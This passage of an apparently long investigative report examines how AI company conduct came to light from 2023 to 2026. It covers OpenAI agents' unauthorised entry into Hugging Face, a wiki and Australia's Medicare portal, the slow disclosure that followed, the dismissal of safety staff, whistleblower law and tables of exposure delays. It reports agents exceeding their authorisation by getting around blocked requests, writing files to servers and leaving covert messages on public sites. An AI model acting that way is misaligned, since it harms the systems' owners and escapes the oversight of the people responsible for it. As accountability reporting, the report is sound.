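The researchers' evidence suggests OpenAI may have known much earlier. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki, and the researchers inferred that staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. If that happened on 22 June, OpenAI stayed silent for about 11 weeks. But the test or training run may have just ended, and some agents returned on 1 July, which is slight evidence against a deliberate shutdown. Reuters reports that OpenAI employees made repeated visits after the episode, which would fit a later discovery.

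The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. A date before 4 September would prove that OpenAI knew about the incident before the story came out. The date also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two for the most severe. Until the Commission or OpenAI releases the date, the claim that OpenAI withheld the incident for weeks remains disputed.

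Willison did not understand why OpenAI would try to hide something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. His doubt is reasonable, but the evidence had been public since May and nobody had recognised it, so an executive could have hoped it would remain unnoticed.

### Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

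Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November at a senator's request, show what happened next. The following dates, in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident during a review of billions of past test and training runs.
- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.
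- At 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed that the portal had a security weakness.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials finally heard about it.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The delay from 18 June to 10 September was 84 days, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time.

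The email was a poor way to notify the agency. It said that an OpenAI model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and OpenAI offered a briefing. But the email described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where the agency would expect reports from well-meaning members of the public. OpenAI employs people to deal with governments, and they could have telephoned the Australian government. The Australian government was largely responsible for the further delay before the news reached the prime minister's office.

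### Was it a hack?

Two days after Albanese's announcement, Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questioned whether the agent had needed to break in. Albanese had said that the agent got around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. Martin examined archived copies of the site's code and found that the site sent users of the statistics service to a guest entrance that required no login. The portal had been open to anyone for more than a decade and kept guest access when it gained a login page in March 2025.

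Martin also suggested innocent explanations for two details in Albanese's account. The site's public code already exposed internal file names. The portal also created temporary image files whenever someone asked for a chart, which might explain the files the agent supposedly wrote to the server. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

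OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had created the test file and read it back. An ordinary visitor requesting a chart wouldn't do that, so the email is hard to reconcile with the most innocent version of events. But OpenAI also said that the model had needed no private account or password, which fits Martin's evidence about the open entrance.

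The agent probably entered through an unsecured access point and then did things the site's owner had not intended. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders could not check the extent of what it did. The access is admitted, but people still dispute whether to call it a "hack".

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access to government websites and for its handling of the response. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had answered for the exit agreements in 2024, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in early October. OpenAI admitted to their inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's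 *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

### Failing to notice and failing to tell

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had also reached US government websites, and Sam Altman admitted that the company had been slow. OpenAI made the disclosure under some pressure, two days after Albanese's announcement and after a report by the non-profit laboratory Transluce. Transluce had used public records to trace agents probing other sites in Australia and the United States in May and June. OpenAI told Martin that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

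| Incident | Access began | OpenAI knew | First published | OpenAI told the public or those affected | Exposure lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 5 days | Less than a day |
| DseWiki | 24 May | Disputed | 4 September, by Reuters | By 7 September | 103 days | Disputed: weeks, perhaps about 11 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September, by the prime minister | 10 September | 97 days | At least 29 days |
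| US government websites | Unclear | By 25 September | 25 September, by OpenAI | By 25 September | Unclear | Unclear |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's failure was almost entirely in detection. It did not know for nine days that its agents had broken in, and then disclosed the break-in promptly. It could have prevented the attack if staff had understood the warnings in June and early July, but at that point there was no break-in to disclose.

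In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the access and then at least 29 days to tell the agency, counted in Australian time. The first delay is easier to excuse, because an agent that misbehaves briefly is hard to find among billions of runs. OpenAI told Martin that it was putting the most serious incidents first, had to verify each case and expected the whole review to take months. That explains why it could not produce a full list in August, but not why it took another four weeks to report an incident to a public inbox after its security team had written it up.

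Members of Congress had also been asking about other incidents during those weeks. The Texas congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August to ask how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, and how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits. OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to Casar (2026), the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe or count them.

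The footnote may refer only to the message board and internet access that OpenAI had described in its technical report five days earlier. But OpenAI's security team had also had a record of the Medicare incident for at least 19 days. The company could argue that an agent in a test was not "deployed", so Casar's wording did not cover it. That would be a narrow reading of a letter plainly meant to find out whether there had been other incidents. This is better evidence of withholding than the anonymous accounts of the wiki case, because it rests on dated documents.

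OpenAI probably broke no American law by staying silent. Nolan reported in September that no US legislation required it to disclose such incidents, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the transparency laws passed so far would not cover them. Services Australia still had good reason to want to know about a weakness in its server, and an explanation would have helped the wiki's moderator, who was deleting thousands of pages.

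The delays between publicity and correction are less informative. OpenAI began containing the Hugging Face agents four days after the victim's announcement. The agents on DseWiki had left 64 days before Reuters wrote about it, so publicity cannot have stopped them. After the Reuters story, OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment incidents.

### Official inquiries

American officials asked for records well before most of the facts came out. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, demanded all materials on any earlier case in which an OpenAI model or agent had entered a computer system without authorisation. A full answer would have covered the wiki and the Medicare portal, if OpenAI knew about them when it replied. In a letter on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert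 messages on public websites over several weeks, and whether it had refused METR and Redwood any information.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of Australia's formal review but did not release the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The full text is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found that "the initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate", though OpenAI had been constructive after that.

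The review also criticised the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none for recognising an incident like this one, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough. The reviewers thought the case mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's readiness than for the damage it did.

The recommendations are weaker than some headlines implied. The reviewers asked the government to "consider" requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, to be reported within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

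## Staff who spoke out, and what happened to them

Outsiders could trace OpenAI's agents through other people's server logs, but a skipped safety review or a theft of internal discussions may leave no evidence outside the company. The public usually learns of such incidents only if someone on the staff talks.

Some employees who speak out disclose facts, such as a test that went ahead without approval. The company has records that would confirm or refute such a claim, and a reporter can ask about it. Others warn about risks, such as their employer building systems it won't be able to control. Records can't settle a prediction, so readers have to judge it by the person's reasons and expertise. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere but weak evidence that they are right.

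### Microsoft's Bing test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI staff believed it contained a then-unreleased version of GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board later learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

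Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he said Microsoft had looked further and found that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them later.

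The main claim therefore counts as admitted, with an exposure lag of at least 17 months. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and the claim would still count as disputed if Microsoft had kept to its first answer. Shaw may have relied on a colleague who didn't know about the tests, but the denial was specific, confident and wrong, which is a reason not to treat a company's denial as conclusive.

OpenAI's directors had not known about the unapproved test either. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned the missing approval. No public evidence shows that the test did serious harm. The episode matters mainly because the companies had set up a safety check and then skipped it for one of the first models it was meant to cover.

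### The theft from OpenAI's internal forum

A month later, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

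This is also a disclosure of fact, and OpenAI has admitted it. The company's reasons for keeping quiet were that nobody had stolen information about customers or partners, and that it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The first is a fair reason not to write to customers. Outsiders can't check the second, and the FBI would have been better placed than OpenAI to judge it. At least 14 months passed between the staff meeting and the article.

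Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, had already alluded to the break-in on a podcast. OpenAI had fired him that spring. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report in The Information that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, were fired for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had formally warned him for sending directors a memo about weak security, and later told him that the memo was why it had fired him instead of warning him again.

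OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, and the reason remains disputed. It also said it had dealt with the forum intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. That doesn't conflict with his memo, which was about OpenAI's protection against spies in general.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. The signatories warned that AI could entrench inequality, spread manipulation or even, if people lost control of it, cause human extinction. They also said that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, but they did not accuse any company of a particular act.

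They asked companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking away pay they have earned.
- Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former staff may criticise the company publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

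The last request went furthest, because it would have let staff decide when the official routes had failed, and few employers would agree to that. The signatories asked for it because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee of the board. The reply did not address the last request. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI at OpenAI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

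Many people found the letter hard to take seriously in 2024. Platformer's column expressed sympathy for people who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, but said the safety argument had begun to feel tedious because the harms of chatbots had so far been more funny than frightening. That was a reasonable impression then. The agent break-ins of 2026 made loss of control much less hypothetical, though they were far less serious than human extinction.

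### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns, which Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, called a remarkable show of solidarity.

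One of them, Evan Hubinger, led the company's alignment research. He put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). This was his personal estimate, not Anthropic's reply. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development the same month. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs, but opposed a general pause. Amodei thus accepted much of Coxon's worry about the technology, but not Coxon's criticism of Anthropic.

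Hubinger's agreement makes the warning more credible, because a well-informed person with a job to lose held a similar view, but it doesn't provide a way to check the warning. Also, two colleagues who have read the same internal research and talked to each other for years are not independent witnesses.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is harder to classify. Robinson says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, so he presumably knows a lot about how the company prepares them. But his central charge, made in an Atlantic essay, was that the company's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). No document could prove or disprove that, so it belongs with the warnings. OpenAI replied in equally general terms that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according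 to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On Thursday 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the article did not name them, but the Journal later identified them, citing anonymous sources, as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

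OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The statement did not include what the information was or who had received it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which described their jobs and gave their side of the dispute. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He had also been METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni worked on that investigation too, and on an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't follow. Wang co-led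 work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI has not published separate reasons for the three dismissals, so the second column below relies on what the researchers say the company told them.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written | The procedures in force at the time and his messages to METR |
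| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | His messages to those executives and the material he sent |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Access logs, the request to the IT department and her message to the executive |

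Korbak said on X that he was told in a meeting why he was fired, but never in writing (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

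OpenAI responded on 9 October. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI praised the three researchers in the same statement for their willingness to challenge ideas.

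### What the two sides agree on

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers, that its stated reason was their handling of information, or that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. The two sides also agree on most of what should happen next. The researchers urged OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion with other safety groups. OpenAI accepted these recommendations in an internal memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), and said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

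They disagree about whether the three broke a rule, and outsiders have not seen it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the "pattern of misconduct" went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that the sharing was at least part of the complaint. But Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when Fortune asked about them. The company also did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had violated.

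Telling the public that there was something worse, without saying what, leaves the researchers nothing specific to deny, though an employer has ordinary reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, including the privacy of the people it fired and a possible lawsuit. The researchers had already heard a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them and that they believed the rumour was based on a mistake. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own work.

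Their carefully worded defence does not rule out a technical breach. They wrote that they did not "believe" they had gone outside their jobs, and that Korbak had made "every effort" to follow policies as they then stood. If, as they say, OpenAI was writing its policies during the investigation, an action that was normal in July could have broken a procedure by September without anyone acting in bad faith. OpenAI's reference to "established" procedures suggests it thinks the rules were clear.

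METR has the other half of Korbak's correspondence, so it could confirm some of his account, but publishing the correspondence might expose confidential details. Wang's account would be much simpler to check, because three timestamps would show whether she asked the IT department to remove her access, when she opened the email and how soon she reported it.

### Was it retaliation?

The timing looks bad for OpenAI. All three had posted on X in September about safety concerns or in favour of slowing AI development. Just two days before the news broke, as Bot Mutiny notes, a New York Times article had described OpenAI executives disregarding warnings from their own staff. OpenAI had also just cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.

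By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the summer's *Pacing the Frontier* petition, and Curi describes staff who openly criticised a political group funded by OpenAI's president and helped change the company's stance on regulation. Publicly disagreeing with the company was therefore not enough to get someone fired. Frequent contact with outside organisations was rarer, and two of the three say OpenAI gave that as the reason. That reason fits a real breach of confidentiality about as well as it fits a company that wanted less scrutiny, and it does not explain Wang's dismissal.

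The three dismissed employees say their work with outsiders was authorised, and none of them describes reporting wrongdoing to an authority, the press or the public before being fired. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who had questioned OpenAI about its agents, said the company seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", but the term fits the three better after their dismissals, when they published their letter.

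Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, made the case against OpenAI more strongly. All three help AI whistleblowers, and their commentary is advocacy for one side. They point out that Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea on 12 September. Later that month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI fired the three employees two days after the signing.

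The paper makes a fair point about the dates, but it goes too far when it summarises the case as a company that promised to share information with evaluators and then "reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators". A promise that METR may see certain material doesn't authorise every employee to send it anything, and the summary leaves out Wang's email access. Whether the firings were retaliation remains disputed.

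OpenAI had faced a similar argument earlier in the year. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* relays a Wall Street Journal report about Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her in January for discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. As with Aschenbrenner and the October three, the company cited conduct, and the public cannot tell whether that was the real reason.

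### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain reports, or from using a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

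The protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, and probably most of the engineers, lawyers and administrators who might come across a damaging document. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to an authority or a superior, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

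The law protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

An employee who sues must show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. If they do, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

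### The federal bill and the European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It is not yet law, and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The bill is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and let them report to Congress. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if that failure is legal. Employers could not use arbitration clauses to keep cases out of court. But like SB 53, the bill does not protect people who go straight to the press.

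In the European Union, anyone with a professional connection to a developer can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 the office opened an encrypted channel through which people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. For the first eight months, it could offer them confidentiality but, in most cases, no protection from retaliation over AI Act reports. That protection began on 2 August 2026, when the EU's whistleblower directive was extended to the Act.

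Of the three, only the directive can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The person must still be reporting a breach of law. National courts in Europe enforce the protection, so an employee in San Francisco can use the channel but would probably struggle to get a job back through it.

### Whether the laws would have helped

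Most of these disclosures happened before any of the rules applied. The table below treats all three rules, including the federal bill, as if they had been in force at the time.

| Case | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU channel and directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo tells a newspaper about the Bing test | No | No | Probably not, since the test was in India |
| Sources tell a newspaper about the forum theft | No | No | Only if OpenAI had breached a security duty and the conditions for going public were met |
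| Aschenbrenner sends directors a memo on security | Doubtful | Probably | Possibly, if he reported a breach |
| The "Right to Warn" letter | No | No | No, since it alleges no specific breach |
| Coxon and Robinson publish their warnings | No | No | Probably not |
| Korbak and Balesni talk to outside safety groups | No | No | Probably not |
| Balesni raises concerns with directors and executives | Possibly | Possibly | Only if he reported a breach |
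| Wang opens an executive's email | No | No | No |

The federal bill would have made the most difference in Aschenbrenner's case. His internal memo was about the risk of foreign spies stealing AI technology, which is close to the bill's definition of a security vulnerability. Under SB 53, he would have had to connect weak security to a specific catastrophic danger and show that assessing such dangers was his job.

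Balesni could make the strongest argument under current law. He worked on tests for misaligned behaviour, so he was probably a covered employee, and a report to directors or senior executives could plausibly be protected. He would have to show that he had told them about a specific and substantial danger, which his public account does not establish. If he could, OpenAI would have to support its own explanation with strong evidence, and the public might learn what that explanation was.

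Neither American measure covers Korbak's conversations with METR, even though his job included passing on technical facts about a dangerous incident. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), twenty House Democrats also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI has no legal duty to grant the lawmakers' request, and a written rule on outside contacts would protect staff only as long as the company chose to follow it.

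## Which channels worked, how fast, and what they missed

Current and former employees exposed conduct that had left no public trace, but most took more than a year. Grok's users exposed changes to its instructions within hours. The table below gives the three lags for 24 exposures from 2023 to 2026. "Open" means the company has never admitted the conduct, and a minus sign means the conduct stopped before publication.

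| Case and date of publication | Channel | Exposure lag | Disclosure lag | Correction lag | What changed | Standing of the main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's YouTube transcripts, April 2024 | Leak | 13–28 months | Open | None | Nothing known | Disputed |
| OpenAI's 20% computing pledge, May 2024 | Leak | Up to 10 months | Open | None | Nothing known | Disputed |
| Rushed GPT-4o tests, July 2024 | Leak | 2 months | 2 months | None | Nothing known | Partly admitted |
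| Theft from OpenAI's forum, July 2024 | Leak | At least 14 months | At least 14 months | None | Nothing known | Admitted |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Leak | Unknown | Unknown | −13 to 0 days | Passages deleted | Admitted |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Former staff | 4½–5½ years | 1 month to 5½ years | 6 days | Clause dropped | Admitted |
| Bing's test in India, June 2024 | Former staff | At least 17 months | At least 17 months | None | Nothing known | Admitted |
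| Books3, August 2023 | Public technical evidence | 34 months | Unclear | −1 month | Dataset taken offline, copies remained | Admitted or documented |
| YouTube subtitles in the Pile, July 2024 | Public technical evidence | At least 42 months | Unclear | None | Nothing known | Admitted |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B, December 2023 | Public technical evidence | At least 16 months | About 9 months | −1 day | Dataset withdrawn, later cleaned | Admitted |
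| Grok ignoring critics of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Public technical evidence | 1 week at most | Unclear | Under 1 day | Line removed | Admitted |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Public technical evidence | Hours | Under 2 days | Under 1 day | Prompt restored | Admitted |
| Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025 | Public technical evidence | Under 1 day | About 3 days | Under 1 day | Update withdrawn | Admitted |
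| Grok's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Public technical evidence | 2 days or less | 6 days or less | 4–6 days | Line added | Admitted |
| OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, September 2026 | Public technical evidence | 103 days | Disputed | −64 days | Agents had already left | Admitted |
| Llama 4 Maverick's ranking, April 2025 | Document checking | 2 days | A few days | 5 days | Public version ranked | Admitted |
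| Google's Gemini video, December 2023 | Document checking | Days | Same day, in part | 9 months | Video unlisted | Partly admitted |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, February 2026 | Document checking | 5 days or less | Open | None | Nothing known | Disputed |
| OpenAI's use of LibGen, by March 2025 | Affected party | 3 years or more | 3 years or more | About −3 years | Use had ended in 2021 | Admitted |
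| Meta's use of LibGen, by March 2025 | Affected party | At least 14 months | Open | None | Nothing known | Documented |
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, January 2025 | Affected party | 6–10 weeks | 6–10 weeks | Unclear | Promise to future contributors | Admitted |
| Private testing on LMArena, April 2025 | Affected party | 13 months | Disputed | Partial | New labels, practice continued | Admitted |
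| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Affected party | 5 days | Under 1 day | 4 days | Agents contained | Admitted |
| Medicare portal, September 2026 | Company's own disclosure | 97 days | At least 29 days | Unclear | Apology, promised safeguards | Access admitted |

Authors who sued OpenAI and Meta count as affected parties, although they needed a court to make the companies hand over documents. The Medicare case counts as the company's own disclosure because Australia's prime minister announced what OpenAI had told his government.

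### Speed by channel

The ranges and medians below treat each bound as if it were the exact figure, so "at least 14 months" counts as 14.

| Channel | Exposures | Range of exposure lags | Median exposure lag | Correction lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5, of which 4 have a known lag | 2 to 28 months | About a year | One case: −13 to 0 days |
| Former staff | 2 | 17 months to 5½ years | About 3 years | One case: 6 days |
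| Public technical evidence | 8 | Hours to 42 months | 8 weeks | Seven cases: −64 to 6 days, median under a day |
| Document checking | 3 | 2 to 5 days | Under a week | Two cases: 5 days and 9 months |
| Affected party | 5 | 5 days to 3 years | 13 months | Two cases: −3 years and 4 days |
| Company's own disclosure | 1 | 97 days | 97 days | None known |

These cases are few and not a random sample, so they describe what happened in these four years but can't predict how long the next leak will take. The medians are also sensitive to single cases. Public technical evidence has a median of eight weeks, but four of the exposures in that group took a week or less and the other four took more than three months. Without the YouTube subtitles case, the median would be one week, and without any one of the Grok cases, it would be 103 days.

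Some of the starting dates are debatable. Willison lists test edits by the agents on another wiki page on 11 May, 13 days before they reached DseWiki, and counting from then gives 116 days. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking to 9–13 July, which would make that exposure lag seven days. Rescana, a cybersecurity company, says OpenAI found supporting evidence on 18–19 July, so the disclosure lag could be two days. None of these alternative dates would move a case from fast to slow. The disclosure lags are less certain, as the wide range for the exit agreements shows.

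### Public evidence, personal risk and a known culprit

The clearest difference between the fast and slow cases is whether the evidence was public. The 11 exposures that came from public technical evidence or document checking have a median lag of about five days, compared with about 13 months for the other 12 with a known lag. Four of the 11 concern Grok, and counting those four as one case raises the first group's median to about eight weeks, which is still well below 13 months.

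This explanation fits the YouTube subtitles worst. Anyone could download them for at least 42 months before reporters told the video-makers. Public evidence exposes conduct quickly only if someone who objects to the conduct looks at it. Grok's odd replies appeared in front of people who had asked about baseball, while the subtitles were in a large text file that a video-maker had no reason to open.

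Exposures also took longer when somebody had to risk money or a career. Among the cases where the delay is known, the six that came from leaks or former staff took a median of about 15 months to become public, compared with about ten weeks for the rest. The rushed testing of GPT-4o doesn't fit this pattern. Insiders described it to a newspaper within two months, although OpenAI's staff had as much to lose as anyone.

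Five of the seven exposures by insiders came between 17 May and the end of July 2024, and all five concerned OpenAI. During those weeks the company released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, two of its best-known researchers had just left, and reporters were looking for sources. Each disclosure probably made the next less frightening. If so, these cases aren't independent, and their lags partly measure how long before that period each event happened. For example, a theft in early 2023 and a test in May 2024 became public in the same month.

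People affected by questionable conduct may have nothing useful to publish if they can't tell who is responsible. DseWiki's moderator, for example, could only delete the agents' pages as spam.

Hugging Face is the worst fit, because it announced the break-in three days after the intrusion ended, without knowing whose agents had attacked it. A company with paying customers and a security team has reasons to report an attack by an unknown party that a volunteer cleaning up a dormant wiki mostly lacks. Knowing the culprit matters more after disclosure, since OpenAI could not answer for the attack until it recognised its own agents.

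The LMArena case also shows that exposure can be slow even when the responsible party is known. Cohere's researchers knew whom to ask about private testing, but still spent five months collecting evidence that would persuade other people.

### Deleted lines, changed contracts and trained models

The speed of a correction depended mostly on how hard the conduct was to undo. xAI could revert a prompt in hours because it is a short piece of text on the company's own servers. OpenAI took six days to change its exit agreements, which required lawyers, a memo and a decision about thousands of valuable units. LMArena kept letting companies test several versions and publish one, because the largest developers found the practice useful and LMArena defended it.

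Training is the hardest practice to reverse. A company can delete pirated books or stop using a dataset, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Bloomberg promised to leave Books3 out of later models, but this didn't change its first model, which it had trained on Books3.

Seven of the 24 exposures led to a correction within a week of publication. In five others, the conduct had stopped before publication. LAION and Meta acted because they knew an article was coming, while OpenAI had stopped using LibGen years earlier. A negative correction lag can therefore mean either that expected publicity prompted the correction or that publicity had no effect on it.

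Eight exposures led to no known correction. In several cases the failure could no longer be corrected, because a company cannot redo a hurried week of testing or promptly report a theft that happened a year earlier. The eight include all three disputed claims, since a company that denies a charge or declines to answer it cannot easily announce that it has fixed the problem.

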